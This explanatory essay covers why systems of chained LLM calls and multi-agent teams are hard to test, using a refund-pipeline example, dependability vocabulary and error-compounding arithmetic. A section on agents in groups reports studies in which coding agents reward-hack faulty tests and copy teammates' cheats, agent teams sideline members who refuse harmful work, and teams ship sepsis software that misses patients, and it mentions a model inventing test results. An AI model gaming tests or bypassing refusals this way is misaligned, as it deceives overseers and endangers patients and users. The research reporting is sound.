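# Reliability of systems built from LLM components: why chains of communicating models are hard to test and debug

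## What is a system of LLM components, and what does modular design promise?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Many products call an LLM several times for a single task. For example, one call might summarise a document, a second check the summary, and a third turn it into an email. A system of LLM components is software in which several calls do different parts of a task and the output of one call goes into another. A *component*, or *stage*, is one such call with a fixed role and fixed instructions.

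A system of LLM components looks on a diagram like ordinary software, which programmers have long built from parts they can test and repair one at a time. Whether this approach suits LLM components depends on what a model call is and on what the approach requires.

### A single call

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes only a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until a special token marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens.

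The text that starts this off is the *prompt*. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides it into an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour, a description of the current circumstances (such as the conversation so far), and the task. The standing instructions usually go into a *system prompt*, which the product adds before the user's text without showing it. A prompt does not change the model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model picks up during a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. A second call therefore starts with only the text in its own prompt.

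Writing the prompt is most of what a builder can do. *Advanced usage*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes prompt design as the way to "program" a model (the quotation marks are OpenAI's). OpenAI also warns there that identical requests can return different outputs, which few programmers would accept from an ordinary function such as a sort. Developers can fix a number, the seed, to get what OpenAI calls "(mostly) deterministic" results, but these can still vary because the company sometimes changes its model configurations. A code in each response lets customers notice when it has.

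The builder can't look inside the model either. A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A large model can have trillions of them. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model over the internet. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with LLM systems in live or pilot use during 2025. Seventeen of the teams relied on closed models, and 14 used models off the shelf, without training them further.

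Open weights, which anyone can download, are of limited help because they are numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read like code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every frontier lab, meaning the companies with the most capable models, now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. But the International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted by Computer Weekly, called the behaviour of general-purpose models often difficult to predict, even for developers. Someone who builds a product from calls to these models can therefore control the input text and inspect the output text, but has no line of code in between to find and correct.

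### Why builders split the work, and in what shapes

The main reason to use several LLM calls is to give each one an easier task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide based on the company's work with dozens of teams, describes this as trading speed for accuracy and reports that models generally do better on a complex task when each consideration has its own call. Separate prompts also help, because a prompt tuned for one kind of customer query can do worse on others. Some reasons are more practical. Pan and colleagues found teams that sent simple subtasks to cheap models, teams that paired a speech model with a text model, and a team that kept an old model running because newer ones broke its workflow. Splitting still isn't a good default, and Anthropic advises builders to start with the simplest design that works, often a single well-prepared call.

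Three arrangements are common. In a *pipeline*, the programmer fixes the order in advance, and each component receives output from earlier ones. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses a pipeline to handle insurance approvals for clinicians. It looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. Ordinary code can run between stages, for example to check that an outline has all its headings before the next call expands it. Many pipelines start on a schedule or when an email arrives and then run unattended. Weber notes that the intermediate results go uninspected unless the builder adds checkpoints.

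An *orchestrator* is a component that assigns work to other components, called workers, and collects their results. This design suits jobs whose parts nobody can list beforehand, such as a code change that may touch two files or twenty. *ODSA* (2026) describes an unusually clean version for solving problems. Its orchestrator holds the only running conversation and never attempts the problem itself. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model and receives only the problem and the action the orchestrator assigned to it. The final answer always comes from a worker.

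Agents can also converse without a central controller, dividing the task among themselves and coordinating through a shared message board, votes or auctions. This is the least common arrangement in practice; according to Weber, centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025.

The word *agent* has no settled meaning. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while Jurafsky and Martin reserve it for an LLM that can act by calling other programs. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of reliability, so here an agent is an LLM that can use tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and choose its next step. A *multi-agent system* is several agents that exchange messages, and its *topology* is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others.

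All of these arrangements need ordinary code around the models, because a model can only produce text. If the text contains a request to search a database, another program has to run the search and paste the result into the next prompt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the *harness* and defines an agent as a model plus its harness. A well-made harness also keeps a *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

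### An invented example: the refund pipeline

In an invented example, an online shop answers refund requests with a pipeline of four LLM calls. The shop's policy handbook contains the rule "no refund after 60 days unless the item was recalled". Only the first call receives the customer's email. Every later call receives its own instructions and a note written by the call before it, and the second also receives the handbook.

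On 14 May a customer writes that they bought a kettle on 2 March, have since received a recall letter from the manufacturer, and would like a refund.

| Call | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the facts | The customer's email | "Kettle, bought 2 March. Request dated 14 May, 73 days later. Customer has a recall letter. Wants a refund." |
| 2. Find the policy rule | The note from call 1, and the handbook | The same facts, plus "No refund after 60 days unless the item was recalled." |
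| 3. Decide | The facts and the rule | "Refund. The request is past 60 days, but the item was recalled." |
| 4. Write the reply | The decision and its reason | A polite email that promises the refund and mentions the recall |

This run works, and the customer gets the money the shop owes them. But the result depends on small details in the notes. If the first note had left out the recall letter, or the second had left out the last five words of the rule, the third call would probably have produced a well-argued refusal, and the fourth a courteous email communicating it.

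### What modular design promises

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic account of how to divide a program into parts. It opens with a description of modular design from a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont, in which each module has well-defined inputs and outputs, programmers test it independently before they assemble the system, and afterwards "system errors and deficiencies can be traced to specific system modules". Parnas adds three expected benefits: separate groups can work with little communication, programmers can change one module drastically without changing the others, and a reader can study the system one module at a time.

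The textbooks didn't say where to divide a program into modules. Parnas's test case is a small program that builds an index. It takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. The obvious design follows the order of the processing, with one module each for input, rotation, sorting, and output, plus a master control. Each works directly on tables that earlier modules leave in memory. In the alternative design, only one module contains the details of how the program stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line nine.

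Both designs could end up as the same running program, but they differ in how easy they are to change. If the programmers decide to pack characters into memory differently, they must alter every module of the first design but only one of the second. Parnas calls the principle behind the second design *information hiding*. Each module hides one design decision from the others, preferably one that is difficult or likely to change. Its *interface*, the boundary across which other modules use it, reveals as little as possible. The paper concludes that it is "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart.

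The refund pipeline is a flowchart. Suppose the shop extends its exception to items that arrived damaged. The rule is in the handbook, so only the handbook should need to change. But the first call's prompt doesn't mention damage, and unless that prompt changes too, the new exception will work only when the extracted facts happen to include it. Part of the refund policy is therefore in a component that supposedly has nothing to do with policy. One component could instead be responsible for everything about refund rules, including the list of facts to look for. Most builders seem to prefer flowcharts, though. Pan and colleagues found that 16 of their 20 teams used structured workflows, which they attributed to teams adapting existing business processes. In those teams' defense, Parnas was writing about ease of change rather than wrong answers, and he thought flowcharts were useful enough for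 programs of up to 5,000 or 10,000 instructions.

Hiding information is safe only if the other programmers know what they can rely on. An interface in the narrow sense tells them the form of the exchange, such as that a component takes a date and returns a number. A *specification* also determines, for any input, whether an output is correct. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) illustrate the benefit in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* with a tax calculator that uses no machine learning. One component computes adjusted gross income, another uses that figure to compute deductions, and the last writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income component, since the deductions component handled its input correctly. If every component is correct for its inputs, the whole system is correct. Repairing one component can never make the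 system less correct, although it may expose a bug elsewhere that the first bug had hidden.

Testing relies on the same property. A *unit test* runs one module on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. An *integration test* runs several modules together to check that they work together. When the specifications are good, most of the testing can be done with unit tests, and integration tests mainly have to check the connections between modules. For the refund pipeline, a unit test might give the third call the kettle facts and the rule and check that it returns "refund", while an integration test would send in the whole email and check the reply.

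This is the textbook picture, and Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that working programmers rarely see it. Most real specifications are informal, cover only part of the behaviour, or exist only in somebody's head. Programmers get by because they could in principle write a specification down when a dispute arises and use it to decide whose bug it is. They mostly lack that fallback for a component that learned its behaviour from examples, as every LLM did.

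### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which means that somebody has to judge where the cause lies.

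Suppose the shop's programmer wrote the first call's prompt to ask for the item, the date of purchase and the request, but forgot about recalls. This omission is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months if nobody writes in late about a recalled item. When the kettle email arrives, the first call leaves the recall letter out of its note, and the system now contains an error. Three calls later, the pipeline sends the customer a refusal, and the service has failed. If the same customer had written after 30 days, the same error would have done no harm, because the decision would not have depended on the recall. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the user.

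Which term applies also depends on the level of the system being described. When the first call passes on its incomplete note, that component has failed, although the shop has not yet failed anyone. For the second call, the bad note is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe how failures propagate in general: one component's failure becomes a fault for the next, which produces another error, and so on until a failure reaches the user or the propagation stops. They call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent otherwise. A *silent failure* is one that nothing in the system signals, such as the kettle refusal. A system can also fail because its specification misdescribes what it is for, and no test against that specification will catch this.

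Wang and colleagues apply this vocabulary to LLM agents. A malformed tool call that the agent then corrects is an error without a failure. An unauthorised disclosure of data is a failure whatever the final answer looks like. They also point to a difference from older systems, which can run an integrity check to find out whether stored data has been damaged. For an agent this is not enough, since undamaged text can still be false or come from an unreliable source. The note without the recall letter would pass any such check, because every character would arrive exactly as the first call produced it.

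## Why can every component pass its tests and the system still fail?

Suppose the shop tests each of its four LLM calls on a few hundred examples, and each does well. These results would be strong evidence that the refund pipeline works if the calls were ordinary software with good specifications, but they are much weaker evidence for LLM calls. Kästner and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a specification for what each LLM call should do.

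### Right for every input, or right on average

A specification covers every input, so a tax calculator that gets a single return wrong has a bug. Programmers would consider it broken even if it were right for 98% of its users.

Kästner and colleagues compare this with a program that writes captions for photographs. Nobody can state a rule that separates correct captions from incorrect ones, which is why the developers used machine learning to train the program on examples. Even where right and wrong are clear, developers expect a learned component to get some inputs wrong. They may need 99% accuracy on one problem and be pleased with 30% on a harder one, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a bug. Developers instead measure how often the component does well on a sample of inputs that they hope is representative.

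Measurements of this kind can't simply be combined to predict how a pipeline will perform, because a component's accuracy depends on the inputs it is tested on. A test with inputs drawn from a mix *D* estimates the probability that the component's output is acceptable for an input from *D*. In a pipeline, the component gets its inputs from the previous component, and those inputs have a different mix, *D′*. High average accuracy on *D* doesn't guarantee high average accuracy on *D′*, whereas a specification that holds for every input holds for both mixes.

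Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop's decision call handles 98% of complete notes correctly but only 40% of notes that lack a fact it needs, where the right response is to ask for the fact. In the test set, 5% of the notes are incomplete, so the call scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 95%. In the live pipeline, the extraction call omits a needed fact from 20% of its notes, so the same decision call is right 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 40% of the time, or about 86%. The extraction call may also have excellent test results if its testers checked the item, the date and the request but didn't think to check for recalls.

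### The captioning study

The captioning program is real. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used it in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* to study how errors move between learned components. The program has three components. The first, a visual detector, lists words for what is in a photo and gives each a score, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The second, a language model far simpler than an LLM, turns those words into 500 plausible sentences without access to the photo. The third, a reranker, compares the sentences with the photo and picks one.

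The program captioned one photo "A blender sitting on top of a cake", but the photo contained no blender. The detector had listed one with a score of only 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three components might have prevented the caption.

Another photo got the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer" because the detector had listed a computer that wasn't there. When Nushi and colleagues corrected the detector's list, the caption became worse, describing a person in glasses holding a teddy bear. The corrected list gave more emphasis to the glasses, and the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person wearing them. Nushi and colleagues use the term *non-monotonic error* for cases like this, where improving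 a component can make the whole system worse.

To find out how much each component mattered, they paid people on a crowdsourcing site to correct its output for 1,000 photos. They put the corrected output back into the program, ran the remaining components, and had people rate the new captions.

| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
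| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The detector was not the best component to improve, although the program's designers had expected it to be. Correcting only the objects in its lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, more than correcting both objects and activities did. Correcting only the activities lowered the share slightly, to 57.1%, partly because the language model could not make sensible sentences out of some of the correct verbs. For example, it wrote "A woman holding an office".

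On average, though, the program was more modular than these examples suggest. Correcting the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while correcting them all together gained 29.1. A team that improved all three would therefore have got roughly the gain it expected. The results were more surprising for individual photos, where a correct repair sometimes spoiled a good caption, and for the choice of which component to repair first.

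### Entanglement

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described the general problem from their experience at Google and called it *entanglement*. A learned model combines all its inputs, so a change in the values of one input can change how much each of the others matters. Changes to training data, settings and nearly everything else a developer might adjust can have similarly wide effects. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

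Sculley and colleagues give the example of a signal that has been miscalibrated for a long time. A model trained on this signal has probably adapted to the miscalibration, so if another team quietly corrects the signal, the model's predictions can get worse. When developers stack several models, each trained to correct the one before, they can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. This removes one of the main benefits Parnas expected from modules, that programmers could change one drastically without changing the others.

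The argument can also apply to LLM components, though less obviously. The models that Sculley and colleagues describe adjust to one another during training. Most builders of LLM systems use models off the shelf, but they do adjust the prompts. A programmer typically rewrites the instructions for the decision call until they work with the notes that the extraction call produces, and the resulting prompt may work badly with other notes.

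### Free text between components

The outputs that LLM components pass to each other are also much less predictable. The captioning program's detector could pass on only words from a fixed list and their scores, whereas an LLM call can produce any text. Any change in that text's wording, level of detail or tone changes the next call's input.

Suppose the shop moves the extraction call to a better model, and its note on the kettle email now reads: "Kettle, bought 2 March. Request dated 14 May, 73 days later. Customer states they received a recall letter (not attached). Wants a refund." The old note said only that the customer had a recall letter. The new one is more careful, and a test of the extraction call would score it at least as high. But the decision call has to apply the words "unless the item was recalled", and it might now refuse the refund because nobody at the shop has seen the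 letter. The decision call hasn't changed, and it still passes its own tests because the programmer wrote the test notes in the old style. The handbook doesn't say whether a customer's word is enough, so no specification settles whether a refusal would be a mistake.

Repairing a fault can also cause a new failure if another component was compensating for it. Say the shop counts its 60 days from delivery, but the extraction call reports the order date. The programmer notices that the shop refuses some customers too early and adds "allow five days for delivery" to the decision prompt. Months later, a colleague corrects the extraction call so that it reports the delivery date. The decision call still adds five days, so the shop starts refunding customers who write 63 days after delivery. A model upgrade can break a working workflow in the same way, by correcting an error that another component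 compensates for.

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested repairs on a pipeline much like the shop's. Its four LLM calls rewrite a retail customer's request, make a plan, choose a tool and write the reply. To find the weakest stage, Yoon and Kim replaced each stage's output with that of a stronger model and reran the later stages. The tool-choosing stage caused the most trouble. They then added five worked corrections to one stage's prompt at a time and scored 111 new tasks on a failure index, where lower is better. With GPT-4o mini in every stage, corrections to the tool-choosing stage raised the index by 0.24, while corrections to the rewriting stage lowered it by 0.19, though this improvement could be chance. The pattern was stronger with Qwen3-32B. With Llama 4 Scout, corrections to the tool-choosing stage made almost no difference.

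Yoon and Kim suggest that later stages adapt to the usual mistakes of earlier ones, so correcting those mistakes disrupts them. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. A simpler explanation is that five examples of bad tool choices may have skewed the stage's later choices, in which case the patch never improved the component. When Yoon and Kim inserted the stronger model's choice of tool directly, the index for GPT-4o mini improved by 2.0, so a good enough repair at this stage did help the whole system. Their result is still a warning against assuming that patching a pipeline's worst stage will fix the pipeline. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics problems, where repairing the stage before a lossy handoff left all seven models less accurate than making no repair.

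A system can also fail when each job goes to the component that scores best at it. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) had eight models diagnose 1,190 real hospital patients with abdominal pain. Each model worked alone, ordering tests, interpreting laboratory values and naming the disease. They then built a system that gave each of these jobs to the model with the best score for it. On another 1,190 patients, this system got 67.7% of the diagnoses right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model and 77.4% for the best of 25 other combinations.

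Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score for diagnosis, but in that test it had gathered the information itself. In the combined system it depended on GPT-4o, which sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan. Gemini then tried to order tests, which was no longer its job, and invented the results. This happened with 165 patients, compared with 5 in the best combination. Part of the problem was a poor test of one component. Bedi and colleagues had chosen GPT-4o because it covered the recommended kinds of medical test with few orders, and this measure had practically no correlation with accurate diagnosis (−0.06). But a builder without a specification has to pick some such measure, and nobody could have told from GPT-4o's score that this one was wrong.

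### Agents that behave differently in a group

When the components are agents, they can affect one another's conduct as well as accuracy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Three studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how much the safety of a collection can differ from that of its individual agents.

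In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Of the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the file contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated. When it contained only honest work, 4% did.

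Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some agents also cheated with no teammate's code in view. In that setting, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

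In all these comparisons, the model and the rule against cheating stayed the same, and only other text in the agent's input changed. Teammates' work is therefore another way that live inputs can differ from test inputs. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in real use. They also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

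A group of agents can also override good behaviour by individual members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the model developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Testing a single agent would not reveal one of the mechanisms. When some agents refused to work on a harmful business proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the final proposal seldom contained a refusal.

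To look for further causes, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had either one agent or a team of nine write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both on these data. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Catching fewer cases also saved money, so the teams had traded off the two requirements differently, but in a way that would let many more patients die.

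Transcripts of the sepsis runs point to what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the assembled program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Each coder had a module to finish, and no module covered the safety of the assembled program, so a team could complete every subtask as specified and still deliver a dangerous program.

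The gap on one task also did not predict the gap on another. When the same five models built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of this task less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the behaviour in the transcripts.

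In those experiments, the whole team had one goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users and share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Current models can handle the users' requests one at a time. In 77 scenarios, the paper compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator agent that served everyone. With Claude Opus 5 and a shared computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%, even though the team's members could message one another. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

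Messages often arrived too late to matter. In scenarios where a group ordered food or booked a trip, one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In 94–99% of completed team runs, somebody sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but only 47–67% of completed team runs had the request in that agent's context before it placed the order.

Some of the gap reflects missing information, because only the coordinator receives every user's request directly. But missing information can't explain all of it. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 teams missed some urgent patients' deadlines, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent eventually held all the relevant facts. Teams don't always do worse than the coordinator, either. When Paliskara and colleagues added instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus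 5 teams succeeded with 95.3% of the clinic's patients, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions. Before that change, the same agents had done much worse than the coordinator, and tests of their individual abilities would not have predicted either result.

### Is ordinary software any different?

Programmers of ordinary software may find much of this familiar, an objection Kästner and colleagues raise themselves. For example, telephone companies developed call forwarding and call waiting separately. Each feature worked on its own, but on a busy line both respond to the same incoming call and conflict. Software engineers call this kind of unexpected behavior a *feature interaction*.

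WordPress, a program for running websites, is a smaller example. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag, although both plugins do exactly what their developers specified. To rule this out in advance, the developers would have to think through every combination of plugins. Such interactions are even harder to rule out in the physical world, where a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window can each work perfectly but together send the heat outside. Engineers have therefore always had to test the assembled system as well as run unit tests. Kästner and colleagues conclude that machine learning makes this old problem worse, and that people will keep dividing systems into imperfect modules because they can't handle the complexity otherwise.

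They are right that the tax calculator makes ordinary software look better than it is. But much of the contrast remains, and it is clearest after someone has found an interaction. Anyone who sees the mangled blog post can say what should have appeared. The site's owner can reproduce the problem at will and fix it for every post by running the weather plugin first. With the recall letter, the shop must first decide whether a customer's word is enough. Then it has to put the decision into a prompt and test that prompt on many emails, because the new sentence may affect refunds that have nothing to do with recalls.

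Interactions between ordinary components are also easier to look for than interactions between LLM calls. The plugins interfere only where they edit the same characters, and the telephone features only where they respond to the same event. Engineers can therefore check pairs of features for what they share, which Kästner and colleagues describe as common practice. Two LLM calls share a whole passage of text, and any word in it might matter.

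The difference shrinks where a builder can write at least part of a specification. The 60-day rule is arithmetic, so a few lines of ordinary code could apply it correctly to every input, given the date and whether the item was recalled. The shop could then test that step as thoroughly as a tax calculator. But a model would still have to determine from a customer's email whether the item was recalled, and someone would still have to say what counts as a recall.

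## How do small error rates add up along a chain?

Suppose a chain has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability *p* regardless of what happens at the others. The probabilities multiply, so the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ. If each of the four calls in the refund pipeline is right 95% of the time, the pipeline is right 81% of the time. A chain of ten such steps is right 60% of the time, and a chain of twenty is right 36% of the time.

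The rule also gives the accuracy each step needs. For a 20-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995, which allows one error in 2,000 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) turns the rule into a formula for length: if each step succeeds with probability *p*, a chain can have about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of success falls to *s*. The chance falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and after 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that looks negligible in a test of single steps can allow chains ten times longer.

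These calculations assume that nothing repairs an error, that every task is equally hard, and that one error has no effect on the chance of another. LLM systems violate all three assumptions, and some violations make a chain more reliable than calculated while others make it less reliable.

### Repair

If the system catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors before they do harm, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, it falls from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

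A checker can also spoil correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds two rates to account for this. The checker wrongly flags a share *f* of correct steps, and its attempted corrections break a share *b* of those. The success rate per step becomes *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. Suppose the checker above flags 10% of correct steps and breaks half of those. It still fixes four errors in five, but the success rate per step falls to 94.25%, and the ten-step chain succeeds 55% of the time, which is worse than with no checker. Because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, breaking even a small share of them can outweigh the fixes.

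Real agents repair very different shares of their errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which the first mistake was marked by hand. After that mistake, agents working on software still solved the task 72% of the time, while agents working in a computer terminal did so 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test or an error message often exposes a programming mistake that the agent overlooked. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors, or 76% if the later error was of the same type.

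These percentages measure different things, because a run can correct one step and still fail. But they still show that *c* isn't a fixed property of a model. It also depends on whether a later step has the information needed to detect the error. If the first call of the refund pipeline leaves out the recall letter, the decision call can't restore it, because it doesn't receive the customer's email. For that error, *c* is close to zero however good the model is.

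### Unequal difficulty

Now suppose that half of all tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds with probability 0.9. The average success rate per step is still 0.95, but ten-step tasks succeed with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 67%, rather than the 60% expected if every step had a 0.95 chance of success. At twenty steps the figures are 56% and 36%. Fewer tasks fail because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones.

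This happens only if difficulty varies between tasks. If every task had five perfect steps and five that succeed with probability 0.9, the chain would succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, almost the same as under the simple rule.

How often a chain succeeds depends on how its steps' errors overlap, as well as on the steps' average accuracy. With ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, the chain could succeed as rarely as 50% of the time, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, or as often as 95%, if all ten steps always fail together. The exact figure is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this product is right however the steps depend on each other, while multiplying the steps' average accuracies gives too low a figure if success so far makes the next step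 more likely to succeed.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A component that reads its own earlier output may also read its own mistakes. To test whether this matters, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task that required no planning. The prompt listed words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the addition was right, even if the total was already wrong.

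Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have been free of mistakes after 15 turns, so its accuracy on single turns was falling as the runs went on.

To test whether the growing text alone caused this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue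 with more.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models compute long sums in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error per 10,000 steps. Self-conditioning may therefore be a smaller problem for newer models than for those in which Sinha and colleagues found it.

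For models that didn't reason, removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped. This is harder to do safely with an agent that acts on something outside its prompt. If the agent has overwritten a file, deleting the record of the mistake leaves the wrong file in place. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing the history hurts in such cases. The history also contains information that later steps need. In Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested nine mostly small or older models, success fell faster with length when the models were given a shortened history.

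In ordinary agent runs, errors come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Wang and colleagues cite an older example, in which GPT-4's edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They caution that such comparisons don't establish a cause, because hard tasks produce both the first error and the second.

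Even if errors do cause more errors, this doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, because a flawless run has no earlier errors. At the software rates, ten steps in a row would all be right about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). But over a long run about 4.8% of steps would be wrong, and raising the average accuracy of 95.2% to the tenth power would give only 61%. The main harm is that a run that has gone wrong once is much less likely to get back on course.

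### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, but researchers can measure their length by how long a person would need to complete them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures software tasks this way. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the *p*ⁿ rule with minutes as steps. It gives each agent a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length an agent can manage with 80% reliability (its 80% horizon) should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes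 at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons for its models, so the half-life model was somewhat too optimistic about short tasks.

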